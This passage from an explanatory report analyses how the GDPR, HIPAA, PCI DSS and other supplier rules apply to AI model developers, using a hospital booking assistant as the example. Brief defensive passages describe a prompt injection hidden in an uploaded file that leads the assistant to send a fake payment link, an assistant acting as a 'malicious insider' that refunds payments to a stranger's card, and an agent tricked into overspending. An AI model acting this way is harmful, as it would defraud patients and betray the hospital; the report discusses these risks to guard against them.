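If training was unlawful, an authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, the EDPB accepts that the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided that this is proportionate. The authority may consider cost, technical feasibility, and whether retraining would solve the problem. For a frontier model with millions of users, erasure would presumably be a last resort.

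Opinion 28/2024 then considers how unlawful training affects a model's later use. If the developer uses its own unlawfully trained model and the model still holds personal data, the authority must judge case by case how far the original breach affects that use. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the breach should not affect the later use. The GDPR would still apply to new personal data, such as the patients' prompts, but the original breach would not make that processing unlawful.

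If a model holds personal data, a customer that deploys it as a separate controller must be able to show that its own processing is lawful. The EDPB therefore expects the customer to have made an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained the model unlawfully. The customer should consider the source of the data, including whether they came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. After such a finding, the customer could not plausibly claim ignorance. The assessment should be more thorough where the deployment poses greater risks to the people in the training data.

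A deployer that relies on legitimate interest must also weigh the original breach in its balancing test. Filters that the deployer can't remove may help by making the model less likely to reveal personal data. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law. An authority may consider this declaration, but the EDPB does not treat it as conclusive. National law can be stricter. The EDPB notes that Italy's data protection code bars the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

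For the German hospital, this would mean asking the developer, through the software firm, to describe its training sources and share the results of its extraction tests. The hospital's lawyer would also search for rulings against the developer, starting with those of the Italian and Irish authorities, which have both pursued AI companies. The hospital may not have to do all this. At one point the EDPB describes the deployer as a controller that "acquired the AI model" and processes the personal data itself. That description fits a hospital running downloaded weights better than one that sends prompts to the developer's servers. Elsewhere in the opinion, the EDPB refers only to the controller deploying the model, which could include both.

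If many hospitals asked these questions, developers would have a commercial reason to filter personal data out of their training sets and test for memorisation, which would reduce the risk of leaks. The questions would not address a model's ability to write malicious code, because a developer can build that ability from lawfully collected data. Erasing a model would remove its dangerous abilities, but a data protection authority could order this only because of how the developer had handled personal data.

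### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88c would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train, test and validate AI systems, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Under the package, information would also stop counting as personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another company could.

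The member states at first resisted both ideas. A draft dated 20 February 2026 dropped the new definition (IAPP, *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*). A draft of 15 April rejected Article 88c as well (Agence Europe, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*), even though the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor had supported the article if it came with safeguards. By June, Denmark was complaining that little real simplification for AI was left (Council of the EU, *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text*, 2026). The AI provision returned in a draft of 3 September (Tar, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, 2026).

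The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the main terms. A new Article 88 bis would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, with safeguards and a right to object whatever the legal basis. Health data and other special categories could be present in the training data only as incidental residue. A company that found them would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties. This would ease the problem that the Court of Justice's judgment creates for scraped datasets.

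The privacy campaign group noyb (2026) argues in *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies* that the text would make almost any use of data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, including the use of decades-old chats and social media posts. It regards the listed safeguards as adding nothing because they restate existing duties. Cornelißen reads the text more narrowly, because it refers to Article 6(1)(f) and so would keep the balancing test. On the wording he describes, noyb's "automatically" looks too strong. Even so, the text would largely establish that the developer has a legitimate interest, and a court might give that interest more weight in the balancing.

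The Council kept the existing definition of personal data but added a rule on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other identifiers. Under a new Article 25a, such data would not be personal for a third party that can't identify the people behind them. Processors would remain under the GDPR in every case, so the developer would keep all its duties as a processor even if the software firm coded the patients' names before sending prompts. But if the same developer bought coded hospital records to train its next model and could not identify anyone, the GDPR might not apply to it.

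Under these changes, fewer training runs would be unlawful, so deployers would have less to look for when checking a model's history. The Council would also require a hospital to notify its authority only when a breach was likely to cause a high risk, and would allow 96 hours instead of 72.

None of this was law in early December 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. noyb counts Germany among the text's supporters, but Rudl's account is more specific and includes some of Germany's objections. The European Parliament has not yet agreed its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) covers more than 1,000 amendments proposed by members of the Parliament. Negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission can begin only after the Parliament agrees its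 position. The existing GDPR continues to apply until those negotiations produce a law.

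## When does a developer become a business associate under HIPAA?

A developer becomes a business associate when it handles identifiable health data, which HIPAA calls protected health information, for an American hospital or one of the hospital's suppliers. The status depends on the developer's work, so a developer can acquire it without signing anything. HIPAA then binds the developer directly, and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rules.

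### Who counts as a business associate

HIPAA's covered entities are health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, and health care providers that send certain transactions, such as insurance claims, electronically. Nearly every American hospital is a covered entity. Under *§ 160.103 Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a business associate is someone outside the covered entity's workforce who creates, receives, maintains or transmits protected health information on its behalf for a regulated function, such as billing, data analysis or practice management.

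The information must identify the patient, or give a reasonable basis for doing so, and must relate to health, care or payment for care. If a patient of the American hospital asks the booking assistant to move a heart check-up, the message qualifies. So does the card number the patient types in, because it concerns payment for care. Records the hospital holds as an employer do not qualify, so a manager could ask a model to summarise the nurses' sick notes without triggering HIPAA.

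The definition also includes any subcontractor that handles protected health information for a business associate. In the example, the software firm is the hospital's business associate and delegates reading and answering messages to the developer, so the developer is a business associate too. When HHS extended the definition in 2013, some commenters asked it to exclude subcontractors without routine access to the data. HHS declined, and Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* includes its reasoning.

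Some cloud companies used to insist that they were not business associates and refused to sign agreements, according to *Cloud Service Providers Still Are Business Associates*. HHS rejected that position in October 2016 guidance. Under the guidance, as reproduced in Mintz's *HHS Publishes Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* (2016), a cloud provider becomes a business associate when a covered entity engages it to create, receive, maintain or transmit electronic health information. This holds even if the provider stores only encrypted data and the customer alone has the key. A model developer has a weaker argument than those cloud companies had, because it must decrypt the prompt to answer it.

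If the software firm sent patients' messages through an ordinary API account without the required contract, it would break HIPAA. The developer would still be receiving protected health information on the firm's behalf, perhaps without knowing it. HHS cannot fine a supplier for a violation if the supplier corrects it within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about it, unless the supplier was wilfully neglectful. The case of the receptionist who pastes a patient's letter into a personal chatbot account is harder, because the hospital never engaged the developer and it is doubtful that the developer is acting on the hospital's behalf.

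According to Crowell & Moring's *The Office of Civil Rights Issues Demanding HIPAA Guidance* (2016), a cloud provider is not a business associate when it merely carries the data or receives only de-identified data.

The carrier exception is for services like the post. HHS's *Can a CSP be considered to be a "conduit"* (a CSP is a cloud service provider) confines it to companies that only transmit information and store it no longer than transmission requires. A developer offering zero data retention does more than transmit the text, even though it holds it only briefly, because it also processes the text and generates a reply. Anthropic's practice is consistent with this, since its *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* requires a signed agreement even from customers with zero data retention.

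HIPAA accepts two methods of de-identification. Either an expert determines that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, or the sender removes 18 kinds of identifier and knows of no way to identify the patient from what remains. The second method is hard to use with an assistant that books check-ups, because the 18 include every date about the patient more precise than a year. The firm would have to keep appointment dates away from the model, and patients could still type their own names into the chat.

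### What binds the developer

Under eCFR's *§ 160.102 Applicability*, HIPAA's standards apply to business associates only where the rules provide for it, as they do for most of the duties relevant here.

The largest obligation comes from the Security Rule, which requires a business associate to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the electronic health information it holds. The business associate must start with a risk analysis, a thorough assessment of how the data could leak, be changed without authorisation or become unavailable. It must also control access, record activity on systems that hold the data, train its staff and plan for emergencies. Some measures, including encryption, are "addressable", which means a company may choose an alternative if it documents why the measure would not be reasonable for it.

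Under section 164.502, the developer may use or disclose the data only as its agreement allows or the law requires, and it must normally keep to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The same limit applies to the firm when it writes the prompt. If the task is to change an appointment date, sending the patient's name, date of birth and current appointment is easy to defend, but sending the whole medical record is not.

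Section 164.410 requires the developer to report a breach of unsecured health information without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. Each company in a chain has its own 60 days, unless one is legally the agent of the next. If the developer, the firm and the hospital each used the full period, the patient could learn of a leak 180 days after the developer discovered it. In the German hospital's comparable chain, the report reached the regulator in about five days.

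The business associate agreement makes these duties specific and adds others. It must state what the developer may do with the data and require the developer to safeguard it. It must also require the developer to report security incidents, though the law firm Hunton notes that the parties may decide how detailed and frequent the reports are. The developer must hold its own subcontractors to the same restrictions, help the covered entity give patients access to their records, and make its books and records available to HHS. When the agreement ends, the developer must return or destroy the data if feasible, and continue protecting any it keeps.

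Unlike the GDPR, HIPAA does not require the agreement to let the customer audit the supplier or object to a new subcontractor. An American hospital that wants either right has to negotiate for it.

### Can the developer use the data for itself?

A business associate generally may not use health information in a way that the hospital could not. The agreement may allow two exceptions, letting the business associate use the data for its own "proper management and administration" or combine several covered entities' data to analyze their operations.

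The rules do not define "proper management and administration." Checking traffic for misuse of the service probably qualifies, since a company has to keep its systems secure. Training the next general model is much harder to describe as administration, because it creates a new product for other customers.

HIPAA no longer restricts health information once a supplier has properly de-identified it, so the supplier may train on it or sell it. But HHS treats de-identification itself as a use of the data, so the supplier's agreement must permit it. The firm also can't give the developer a right that the hospital has not given the firm. A hospital can therefore block the use of its patients' conversations as training data, even in de-identified form, with a single clause in its contract with the firm. If the contract permits this use, the hospital may never learn what happened to the data.

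HIPAA is more permissive than the GDPR about de-identified patient data. Removing the identifiers that HIPAA lists is normally enough, whereas a European authority would ask whether anyone could reasonably identify the patients and whether the developer had a legal basis for the processing.

### Penalties

HHS can fine a business associate directly, and the amount depends on how blameworthy the company was. HHS set the figures below in August 2024 and adjusts them for inflation, so newer amounts may be a few per cent higher. The yearly limits reflect an enforcement policy HHS adopted in 2019.

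| Degree of fault | Fine per violation | Yearly limit for identical violations |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not know and could not reasonably have known | $141 to $71,162 | $35,581 |
| Reasonable cause, without wilful neglect | $1,424 to $71,162 | $142,355 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,232 to $71,162 | $355,808 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $71,162 to $2,134,831 | $2,134,831 |

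In the first tier, the yearly limit is lower than the maximum fine for a single violation, so the yearly limit applies. Violations of different provisions or in different years count separately, so a serious failure can cost several times the amounts in the last column.

These sums are small for a frontier developer. At its first-half 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic earns $2.1 million in a little over half an hour. The lower of the GDPR's two fine ceilings could be more than a hundred times higher for the same company. State attorneys general can also sue under HIPAA, and deliberate misuse of health information is a crime, but patients have no right to sue under HIPAA itself.

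According to McDonald Hopkins' *Who is a HIPAA business associate?*, a covered entity may be liable for a business associate that is its agent and acts within the scope of the agency. A developer that sells the same service to everyone, on terms that a hospital can't direct in detail, is unlikely to be an agent. Losing hospitals as customers would probably cost the developer more than a fine.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic cover

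OpenAI and Anthropic both sign business associate agreements, but only for some products and settings. OpenAI reviews requests for API agreements case by case, usually within a few business days, and occasionally refuses one. Anthropic lets the main administrator of a Claude Enterprise account accept its agreement online. For API customers, Anthropic staff must also turn the arrangement on.

The table draws on OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* (November 2026 version), OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (March 2026), and Anthropic's current list.

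| Product or setting | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer plans | Free, Plus and Pro excluded; a separate ChatGPT for Clinicians has its own agreement | Free, Pro and Max excluded |
| Workplace chat | ChatGPT for Healthcare, and ChatGPT Enterprise with a "regulated workspace"; ChatGPT Business excluded | Claude Enterprise, once the administrator activates the HIPAA settings |
| API | With modified retention | On a HIPAA-ready account, or with zero data retention |
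| Batch jobs and file uploads through the API | Covered | Excluded, and switched off on HIPAA-ready accounts |
| Coding agent on the user's own computer | Codex, when signed in to an eligible account | Claude Code in the terminal or desktop app, with the HIPAA configuration or zero data retention |
| Coding agent in the cloud | Covered | Excluded |
| Outside services that the model connects to | Not automatically covered | Data sent to them excluded |

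Modified retention means either zero data retention or a setting under which OpenAI does not log customers' content for abuse monitoring and human review. OpenAI still runs automated safety checks. It may keep the results indefinitely if they contain none of the customer's text, and may end the agreement if the results indicate persistent or material violations. Anthropic's HIPAA-ready API instead keeps data for its standard period, which also gives health customers access to its newest models. HIPAA permits both approaches because it regulates how a supplier protects data and does not require deletion after each answer.

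The lists change quickly. In March, OpenAI told ordinary Enterprise customers to keep health data out of its coding agent, Codex, and out of web search, which could pass information to outside companies. By November it covered Codex and had set up eligible workspaces to search its own index without sending queries to providers such as Bing. Health customers presumably gave OpenAI a reason to build the more private search tool, but the model behind it did not have to change.

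Coverage also gives little indication of how safe a feature is. Anthropic covers the mode in which Claude Code acts without asking the user's permission, and lets the customer decide whether to allow it, but excludes the Batch API, which only answers many prompts together. OpenAI covers the data that Codex sends to OpenAI's servers, but not what Codex does on the customer's machines. If a coding agent deleted a hospital's appointment records, the hospital could have a serious HIPAA problem even though the developer had kept to its agreement.

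One Anthropic page lists Claude in Microsoft Foundry as covered, whether Anthropic or Microsoft hosts the model, but another excludes services bought through an outside cloud provider from Anthropic's agreement. A hospital buying through Foundry should get a written answer on whether the agreement applies before it sends any patient data.

### The American hospital's contracts

The American hospital needs an agreement with the software firm, and the firm needs one with the developer. HIPAA does not require a contract between the hospital and the developer. If the hospital had an agreement with Anthropic for its own staff's use of Claude, it would not extend to the firm, because Anthropic's agreement covers only the organisation that accepted it, so the firm would still have to sign one for its own API account.

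OpenAI lets one customer handle data from several covered entities, so the firm could serve other hospitals from the same account. The firm would need each hospital's permission and would have to delete a hospital's data if that permission ended. OpenAI also forbids customers from creating accounts on its services for patients. The booking assistant complies because patients use the hospital's website and never sign in to OpenAI.

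The firm would then have to check its software feature by feature. Anthropic's agreement covers ordinary messages to and from the model on its HIPAA-ready API, and the booking tool runs on the firm's own server. If the firm connected the model to an outside company's calendar, Anthropic's agreement would not cover the data sent there, and the firm would need a separate agreement with the calendar company. If the assistant books the wrong patient, the firm is also not allowed to paste the faulty conversation into a support request to OpenAI, although that conversation would be the best evidence of what went wrong.

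HIPAA's limits on use restrict the firm's plan to improve the assistant with old transcripts. Improving it for the hospital's own patients, at the hospital's request, could count as part of the hospital's operations. Using the same transcripts to improve the product for every client would serve the firm's own purpose, so the firm would need de-identified transcripts and the hospital's permission to create them. OpenAI's agreement covers fine-tuning, so OpenAI could do its part in improving the assistant for the hospital. As under the GDPR, deleting the transcripts when the contract ended might not be enough.

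A new Privacy Rule, separate from the Security Rule, will give hospitals 15 days instead of 30 to answer patients' requests for their records, according to Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*. The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, and hospitals have a further 180 days to comply, with extra time to amend some existing business associate agreements. These changes should have little effect on the developer. OpenAI already forbids customers to use its services to maintain the set of records that patients have a right to access, so the hospital should have those records elsewhere.

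### Health questions outside HIPAA

Someone at home who asks ChatGPT or Claude about chest pain normally has no HIPAA protection. The developer is not working for a hospital or an insurer, so it is not a business associate, however sensitive the conversation. If the same person typed the question into their hospital's assistant, it would be protected health information.

The new Privacy Rule will make this boundary more important. It defines a "personal health application" as a consumer app that neither a covered entity nor a business associate manages, and gives patients a right to have their electronic records sent to such an app free of charge. If a chatbot qualified, a patient could send it years of hospital records, and HIPAA would not protect the copy once it arrived.

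Where HIPAA does not apply, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can still act against a company that breaks its privacy promises or treats consumers unfairly. Its Health Breach Notification Rule requires companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records to tell users and the FTC about breaches. Since 2024 the rule has stated expressly that a disclosure the user did not authorise is a breach. The rule covers a record only if it can draw on more than one source. A chatbot linked to hospital records or a fitness tracker fits that description better than one that only receives what the user types.

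Some states go further than HIPAA. Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) requires consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service needs, and lets residents sue. California's medical confidentiality law gives some businesses that offer software for keeping medical information the duties of a health care provider. These laws bind a developer directly for its own dealings with consumers, not through its customers.

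### The proposed Security Rule

HHS proposed a major revision of the Security Rule in January 2025. It had planned a final rule for May 2026, but the government's latest regulatory agenda lists the revision as a "long-term action" projected for July 2027 (McDermott, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, 2026). The existing rule remains in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) takes the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finalise at least part of the proposal.

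The proposal would remove the "addressable" category of measures, with limited exceptions, so a company could no longer avoid encryption by documenting its reasons. It would require multi-factor authentication, vulnerability scans every six months and a penetration test every year. Business associates would have to give their customers written verification of their technical safeguards each year, including an expert's analysis. They would also have to notify customers within 24 hours of activating an emergency plan. The developer would send its verification to the software firm, and the firm would send its own to the hospital.

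The proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow the recommendations of authoritative sources. The EHR Association, which represents makers of hospital record software, complains in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposal does not name those sources. A developer with a large security team can cope with this uncertainty more easily than a small software firm can.

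HHS also wrote that HIPAA protects electronic health information in AI training data, prediction models and algorithm data that a regulated organisation maintains for its regulated work. That comes close to the EDPB's position that a model can contain personal data, although HHS did not set out a test for when it does. Organisations would have to list AI software that handles health information among their technology assets. Their risk analysis would have to consider how much of that information the AI can reach, who receives it, and who sees the output.

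For the booking assistant, this would mean recording that the model processes names and appointments, the developer receives them, and patients read the replies. The analysis might lead the firm to let the assistant open only the logged-in patient's record. The developer would have less to do, mostly certifying security work that large developers already do.

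## When does card data bring a model provider under the payment card security standard?

A card number that a patient of the American hospital types into the chat is covered both by HIPAA, as health information, and by PCI DSS, which protects card numbers whatever the payment is for. A developer is in scope for PCI DSS when it stores, processes or transmits card data for a customer, or when its service could affect the security of that data. But PCI DSS is a private standard, so a developer normally has to comply only if a contract requires it.

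### Who can penalise whom

The PCI Security Standards Council, which the main card companies set up, writes the standard but does not enforce it. According to its *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), card brands, such as Visa, and acquirers, the banks that process card payments for merchants, decide who must comply and how they must prove it. The security vendor Rescana notes that all requirements of the current version, 4.0.1, have been mandatory since 31 March 2025.

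Penalties under the card standard are imposed through contracts. A card brand can penalise a bank in its network. The bank can pass the cost on to the hospital or stop handling its card payments, and the hospital can recover money from the software firm if their contract allows it. Only the firm has a contract with the developer. A data protection authority or HHS can fine the developer directly, but Visa and the hospital's bank normally cannot. Separate rules give financial regulators powers over banks' suppliers.

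Even the card brands' lists of approved suppliers depend on the banks. Mastercard includes a company on its *SDP Compliant Registered Service Provider List* only if a Mastercard customer has registered the company and Mastercard has received proof of its compliance from an approved assessor.

### What is in scope

The full card number triggers the standard. The cardholder's name and the expiry date need protection when they accompany the number. Stricter rules apply to the three-digit security code and the PIN. After the bank has authorised the payment, nobody except card issuers and their suppliers may store them, even in encrypted form.

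The standard covers systems that store, process or transmit card data, systems with unrestricted connections to them, and any others that could affect the security of the data, as well as the people and processes involved. A web server that sends shoppers to a payment page is covered even if it never receives a card number, because an attacker who controlled it could send them to a fake page. A system is out of scope only if its owner has isolated it so well that a break-in there could not affect card data.

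A storage company that holds encrypted card data but not the key may be able to exclude that data from its scope under the standard, an exception HIPAA doesn't have. A model developer doesn't qualify because it decrypts every prompt. Zero data retention would remove most of the requirements about stored data, but the developer would still be processing card numbers.

A supplier can also be in scope without receiving any card data. The PCI Security Standards Council (2024) includes companies whose service only facilitates the handling of card data, for example by passing on the web address of a payment page. Suppose the hospital's web team uses a developer's coding agent to maintain the server that produces its payment page. The developer might receive source code and passwords but no card numbers. Under the Council's *What is the scope of a PCI DSS assessment for service providers*, an assessor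 would check that a supplier with this kind of access has no more than it needs.

It is unclear whether that makes the developer a service provider or whether the agent is just software that the hospital's staff use. At the end of August 2026, the PCI Security Standards Council's *All FAQs* had no entry on AI models, so assessors and banks have to decide.

### What the firm and the developer owe each other

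Under Requirement 12.8, a customer such as the software firm must keep a list of its service providers, investigate each one before engaging it, have a written agreement with it, record who is responsible for which requirements, and check its compliance status at least once a year.

Requirement 12.8 does not oblige the firm to choose a compliant provider, but the firm's own assessment includes any requirement that depends on the provider's service. If the firm sent card numbers to a developer that had never been assessed, it could satisfy 12.8 by recording that fact. But it would fail the requirements on protecting card data inside the developer's systems, because it would have no evidence that the developer met them.

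Under Requirement 12.9, a service provider must acknowledge in writing that it is responsible for the card data it handles for customers, and for those customers' security to the extent that its service could affect it. It must also answer customers' questions about its compliance.

A provider usually demonstrates compliance through an attestation of compliance, a signed summary of an assessment. In HostedPCI's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Attestation of Compliance for Report on Compliance* (2026), an executive signs to confirm that the document fairly represents the results and that the company will maintain its controls at all times. Increase's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standards Attestation of Compliance 2026* (2026) names the outside assessor and lists the assessed services as online payments and card issuing. Customers have to check which services were assessed, because an attestation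 for one product is not evidence about another. A provider without an annual assessment must undergo one when its customers ask, or take part in its customers' own assessments.

A responsibility matrix is a table that shows whether the provider, the customer or both must meet each requirement. For a model API, the developer might be responsible for the physical security of its machines, and the customer for the password-like key that gives access to its account.

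### The council's AI principles

In September 2025, *AI Principles* (Jamieson, 2025) set out the council's 20 principles for using AI in payment systems. The only mandatory one is that anyone who uses AI must still comply with whichever PCI standards apply. This adds no new duty, but it rules out the excuse that a model is too complicated to assess.

The PCI Security Standards Council describes the other 19 as guidance. It does not divide them between developers and deployers, but who can carry them out depends largely on what each company controls.

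| Principle | What the deployer can do | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep secrets and unprotected card data away from the AI | Filter prompts and fine-tuning files | Remove such data from its own training text |
| Log the AI's actions and, where possible, its prompts and reasoning | Record prompts, replies and tool requests, and name a responsible person | Give customers access to the model's reasoning |
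| Test the AI before and throughout its use | Test the whole assistant, and repeat the tests when the model changes | Test the model and explain where it and its training data came from |
| Protect it against malicious input | Restrict its tools and filter what goes in and out | Train the model to resist hidden instructions |
| Make it easy to disable | Keep a way to take bookings without it | Little, since the deployer can simply stop sending prompts |
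| Consider it as a possible "malicious insider" | Plan for the harm it could do with its access | Share evidence of how the model behaves when it has such access |

Deployers are responsible for most of the work. The principles on training data and testing concern developers most directly, and a bank could use them to question a supplier. A developer that refused to answer would break no rule, but it would lose the bank's business.

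The malicious-insider principle is the most relevant to the dangers of capable agents. The hospital's security staff would have to ask what the assistant could do if it turned against them, such as refunding payments to a stranger's card, and how quickly they would notice. They might then remove its access to refunds, which would make this deployment safer, but the developer would still sell the same model to its other customers.

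### Tokens and single-use card numbers

A payment token is a substitute for a card number that the payment provider or card network can match to the real card. Restricting the token to a single merchant, a spending cap or an expiry time makes it much less useful to a thief. The council suggests giving AI systems tokens or single-use card numbers to reduce both their scope under the standard and the harm they could do. If the AI only needs to identify the card, part of the number may be enough, as in "the card ending 4821".

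Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Does PCI DSS apply to virtual (electronic-only) PANs?* (2021), a primary account number (PAN, the full card number) that exists only electronically counts the same as one on a plastic card. Whether the standard applies to single-use numbers depends on each card brand's restrictions on their use, according to the Council's *Does PCI DSS apply to one-time or single-use PANs?* (2021).

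Mastercard sets two conditions for keeping single-use card numbers out of scope, according to HALOCK's *Have you been looking for more information*. A technical control must disable the number after one authorisation, and the systems that handle it must not also handle ordinary card numbers. The second condition would be hard for a chat assistant to meet. If some patients paid with single-use numbers and others typed in their ordinary ones, all the numbers the assistant handled would be in scope.

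### If the assistant sees the card number

In the first version of the booking assistant, the card number ends up in the firm's transcripts and, by default, in the developer's logs. If the patient adds the security code, both companies will still have it after the bank authorises the payment, which the standard forbids.

The standard therefore covers the firm's chat page, server and transcripts, the staff who can read those transcripts, and any connected system the firm has not isolated. It also covers the developer's corresponding systems, including its logs, and the employees who review flagged conversations.

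The firm now needs an attestation that covers the API, and neither of the two largest developers advertises one. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page limits its PCI DSS compliance to "the components of ChatGPT that support delegated payment processing", and the *Trust Portal* offers customers the documents for those components. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, does not include PCI DSS among the audits that cover the API and business products. Anthropic lists two ISO certificates, SOC 2 reports and a HIPAA-ready configuration for its commercial products, but not PCI DSS.

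OpenAI also forbids the practice in ChatGPT. Its *Customer Responsibilities in Safeguarding Financial Data* makes customers solely responsible for keeping card data out of conversations and files. The page mentions the API in its general advice but not in the ban. A firm using the API could hardly treat that omission as permission, since the firm would still lack the attestation.

Banning card numbers is probably much cheaper for developers than complying with the standard. If the API accepted card numbers, the machines that answer every customer's prompts could come into scope. A firm that wants a model to process card numbers could look for a cloud company that resells the developer's model and has an attestation covering that service. It could also run an open-weight model, but the machines running it would then be in the firm's own scope.

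### If the assistant sees only a token

The simpler solution is to change the assistant so that the developer never receives the card number. When a patient is ready to pay, the model calls a payment tool, and the firm's server opens a payment provider's form. The patient types the card number into the form, and the payment provider returns a token to the server. The server uses the token to charge the card and sends the model confirmation of the payment. The firm then no longer needs an attestation from the developer for handling card data.

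The firm's website stays in scope because it determines which form the patient sees. The model could come back into scope for the same reason, since an attacker might hide instructions in an uploaded file that lead the assistant to send patients a link to a fake payment page. The firm can prevent this by letting only its server create payment links and removing all other links from the model's replies.

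Some patients will type their card numbers into the chat anyway. When card data arrives through a channel not meant for it, the standard lets a company either secure the channel fully or delete the data and take steps to stop it happening again. The firm would want to delete the data, but once a prompt has left its server, a copy may remain in the developer's logs for weeks. The firm therefore needs a filter that catches card numbers before they reach the prompt, ideally in the patient's browser.

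### When the AI does the paying

OpenAI needs an attestation for part of ChatGPT because it built a way for people to buy things there. According to OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce* documentation, ChatGPT collects the buyer's payment details, and OpenAI sends them to the merchant's payment provider with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The provider returns a token, which OpenAI passes to the merchant. OpenAI's request to the provider includes the card number itself, according to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*. OpenAI tells users to enter payment details only on its designated payment pages, so the number should not need to pass through the model.

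This arrangement moves card data away from merchants and towards OpenAI. According to Checkout.com's *Accept a payment via ChatGPT* (2026), the details pass through ChatGPT to Checkout.com and never reach the merchant's servers. Some merchants and payment providers connect directly to OpenAI's payment system and handle card data themselves. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* says OpenAI may ask for their attestation before letting them go live, so here the developer checks its business partners.

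OpenAI plans to replace card numbers with network tokens wherever the card allows it, which should reduce the card data it handles. Visa announced in June 2026 that purchases through its partnership with OpenAI would use tokens tied to particular agents and uses (Visa, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that agents might be able to buy from any merchant that accepts Visa. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that the two companies did not yet know exactly what this would look like for users.

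Anthropic has stayed out of payments. The September 2026 blueprint for shopping agents in its *Building commerce agents with Claude* leaves payment to the merchant's existing checkout or a specialist provider. Anthropic's *Claude for commerce* describes Claude as an "intelligence layer, not a storefront or checkout". A merchant could still build an agent that asks for card numbers in conversation, and those numbers would then reach Anthropic.

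Card companies are also working on the risk that an agent buys something its user did not want. EMVCo, the technical standards body they own, has drafted a framework for recording what a customer authorised an agent to buy. Visa says it will enforce users' spending limits, approval requirements and restrictions on types of merchant. The payment network applies these limits outside the model, so they should hold even if someone tricks the model into trying to overspend, but they restrict only the agent's purchases.

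## Which other rules reach developers through their customers?

Besides the GDPR, HIPAA and the card standard, several laws apply to suppliers through their customers' data or business. They differ mainly in how much power they give over those suppliers, from only requiring the customer to put certain terms in a contract to letting regulators name a supplier and inspect it themselves.

Suppose the software firm adapts its assistant for an American car dealer that arranges loans, for a school, for an online shop in California and for a bank. The developer sells the firm the same API each time, but a different rule applies for each customer. The table starts with the rules that give the least power over the supplier. South Korea's law comes last because it is a general data protection law, closer to the GDPR than to the other rules.

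| Rule | Trigger | Duty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Safeguards Rule | A non-bank financial firm gives a supplier customer information | Supplier promises by contract to protect it | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), against the financial firm |
| FERPA (US school records) | A school gives a contractor pupils' records | Contractor uses them only for the school's purpose | Department of Education, mainly against the school |
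| COPPA (US children's data) | An online service for under-13s passes on their data | Supplier gives written assurances of security | FTC and state attorneys general, against the service |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | A business above certain size limits gives a supplier personal information | Supplier accepts limits on use and follows them | State privacy agency and attorney general, against either company |
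| US Bank Service Company Act | A supplier does certain work for a bank | Supplier submits to examination | Federal banking regulators |
| DORA (EU finance) | Regulators designate a supplier as critical | Supplier gives information, admits inspectors and answers recommendations | European supervisory authorities |
| UK critical third parties regime | The Treasury designates a supplier | Supplier tests its resilience and reports incidents | Bank of England and two other regulators |
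| South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act | A company entrusts personal data to a supplier | Supplier keeps to the entrusted purpose and secures the data | Personal Information Protection Commission, against either company |

### Terms the customer must obtain

The Safeguards Rule covers financial firms that are not banks, such as mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. These firms must choose suppliers that can protect customer information, require them by contract to do so, and reassess them periodically. The rule counts a company as a service provider only if it serves the financial firm directly. If a car dealer buys software that runs on a developer's model, the software firm is a service provider but the developer is not, so the developer's obligations depend on its contract with the software firm. HIPAA and the GDPR also cover subcontractors that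 handle the data.

In 2020, the FTC brought a case against Ascension Data & Analytics, a mortgage analytics company, for failing to oversee a supplier. Ascension had hired the supplier to extract text from mortgage documents, and the supplier left the contents on an unprotected cloud server. Reading documents is now a common use of hosted models, so a mortgage broker that sends loan files to a developer could face a similar case if the developer exposed them.

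The school's assistant falls under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which covers schools and universities that receive federal education funds. A school may give a contractor pupils' records without parental consent if the contractor does work that staff would otherwise do and the school keeps direct control over how the contractor uses them. A developer with thousands of customers doesn't take direction from each school, so a school has to rely on its contract with the developer instead.

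FERPA's penalties hardly affect the developer. The Department of Education can withhold funds from the school, and a contractor that improperly shares records can lose access to that school's records for at least five years, but a frontier developer could easily absorb that loss.

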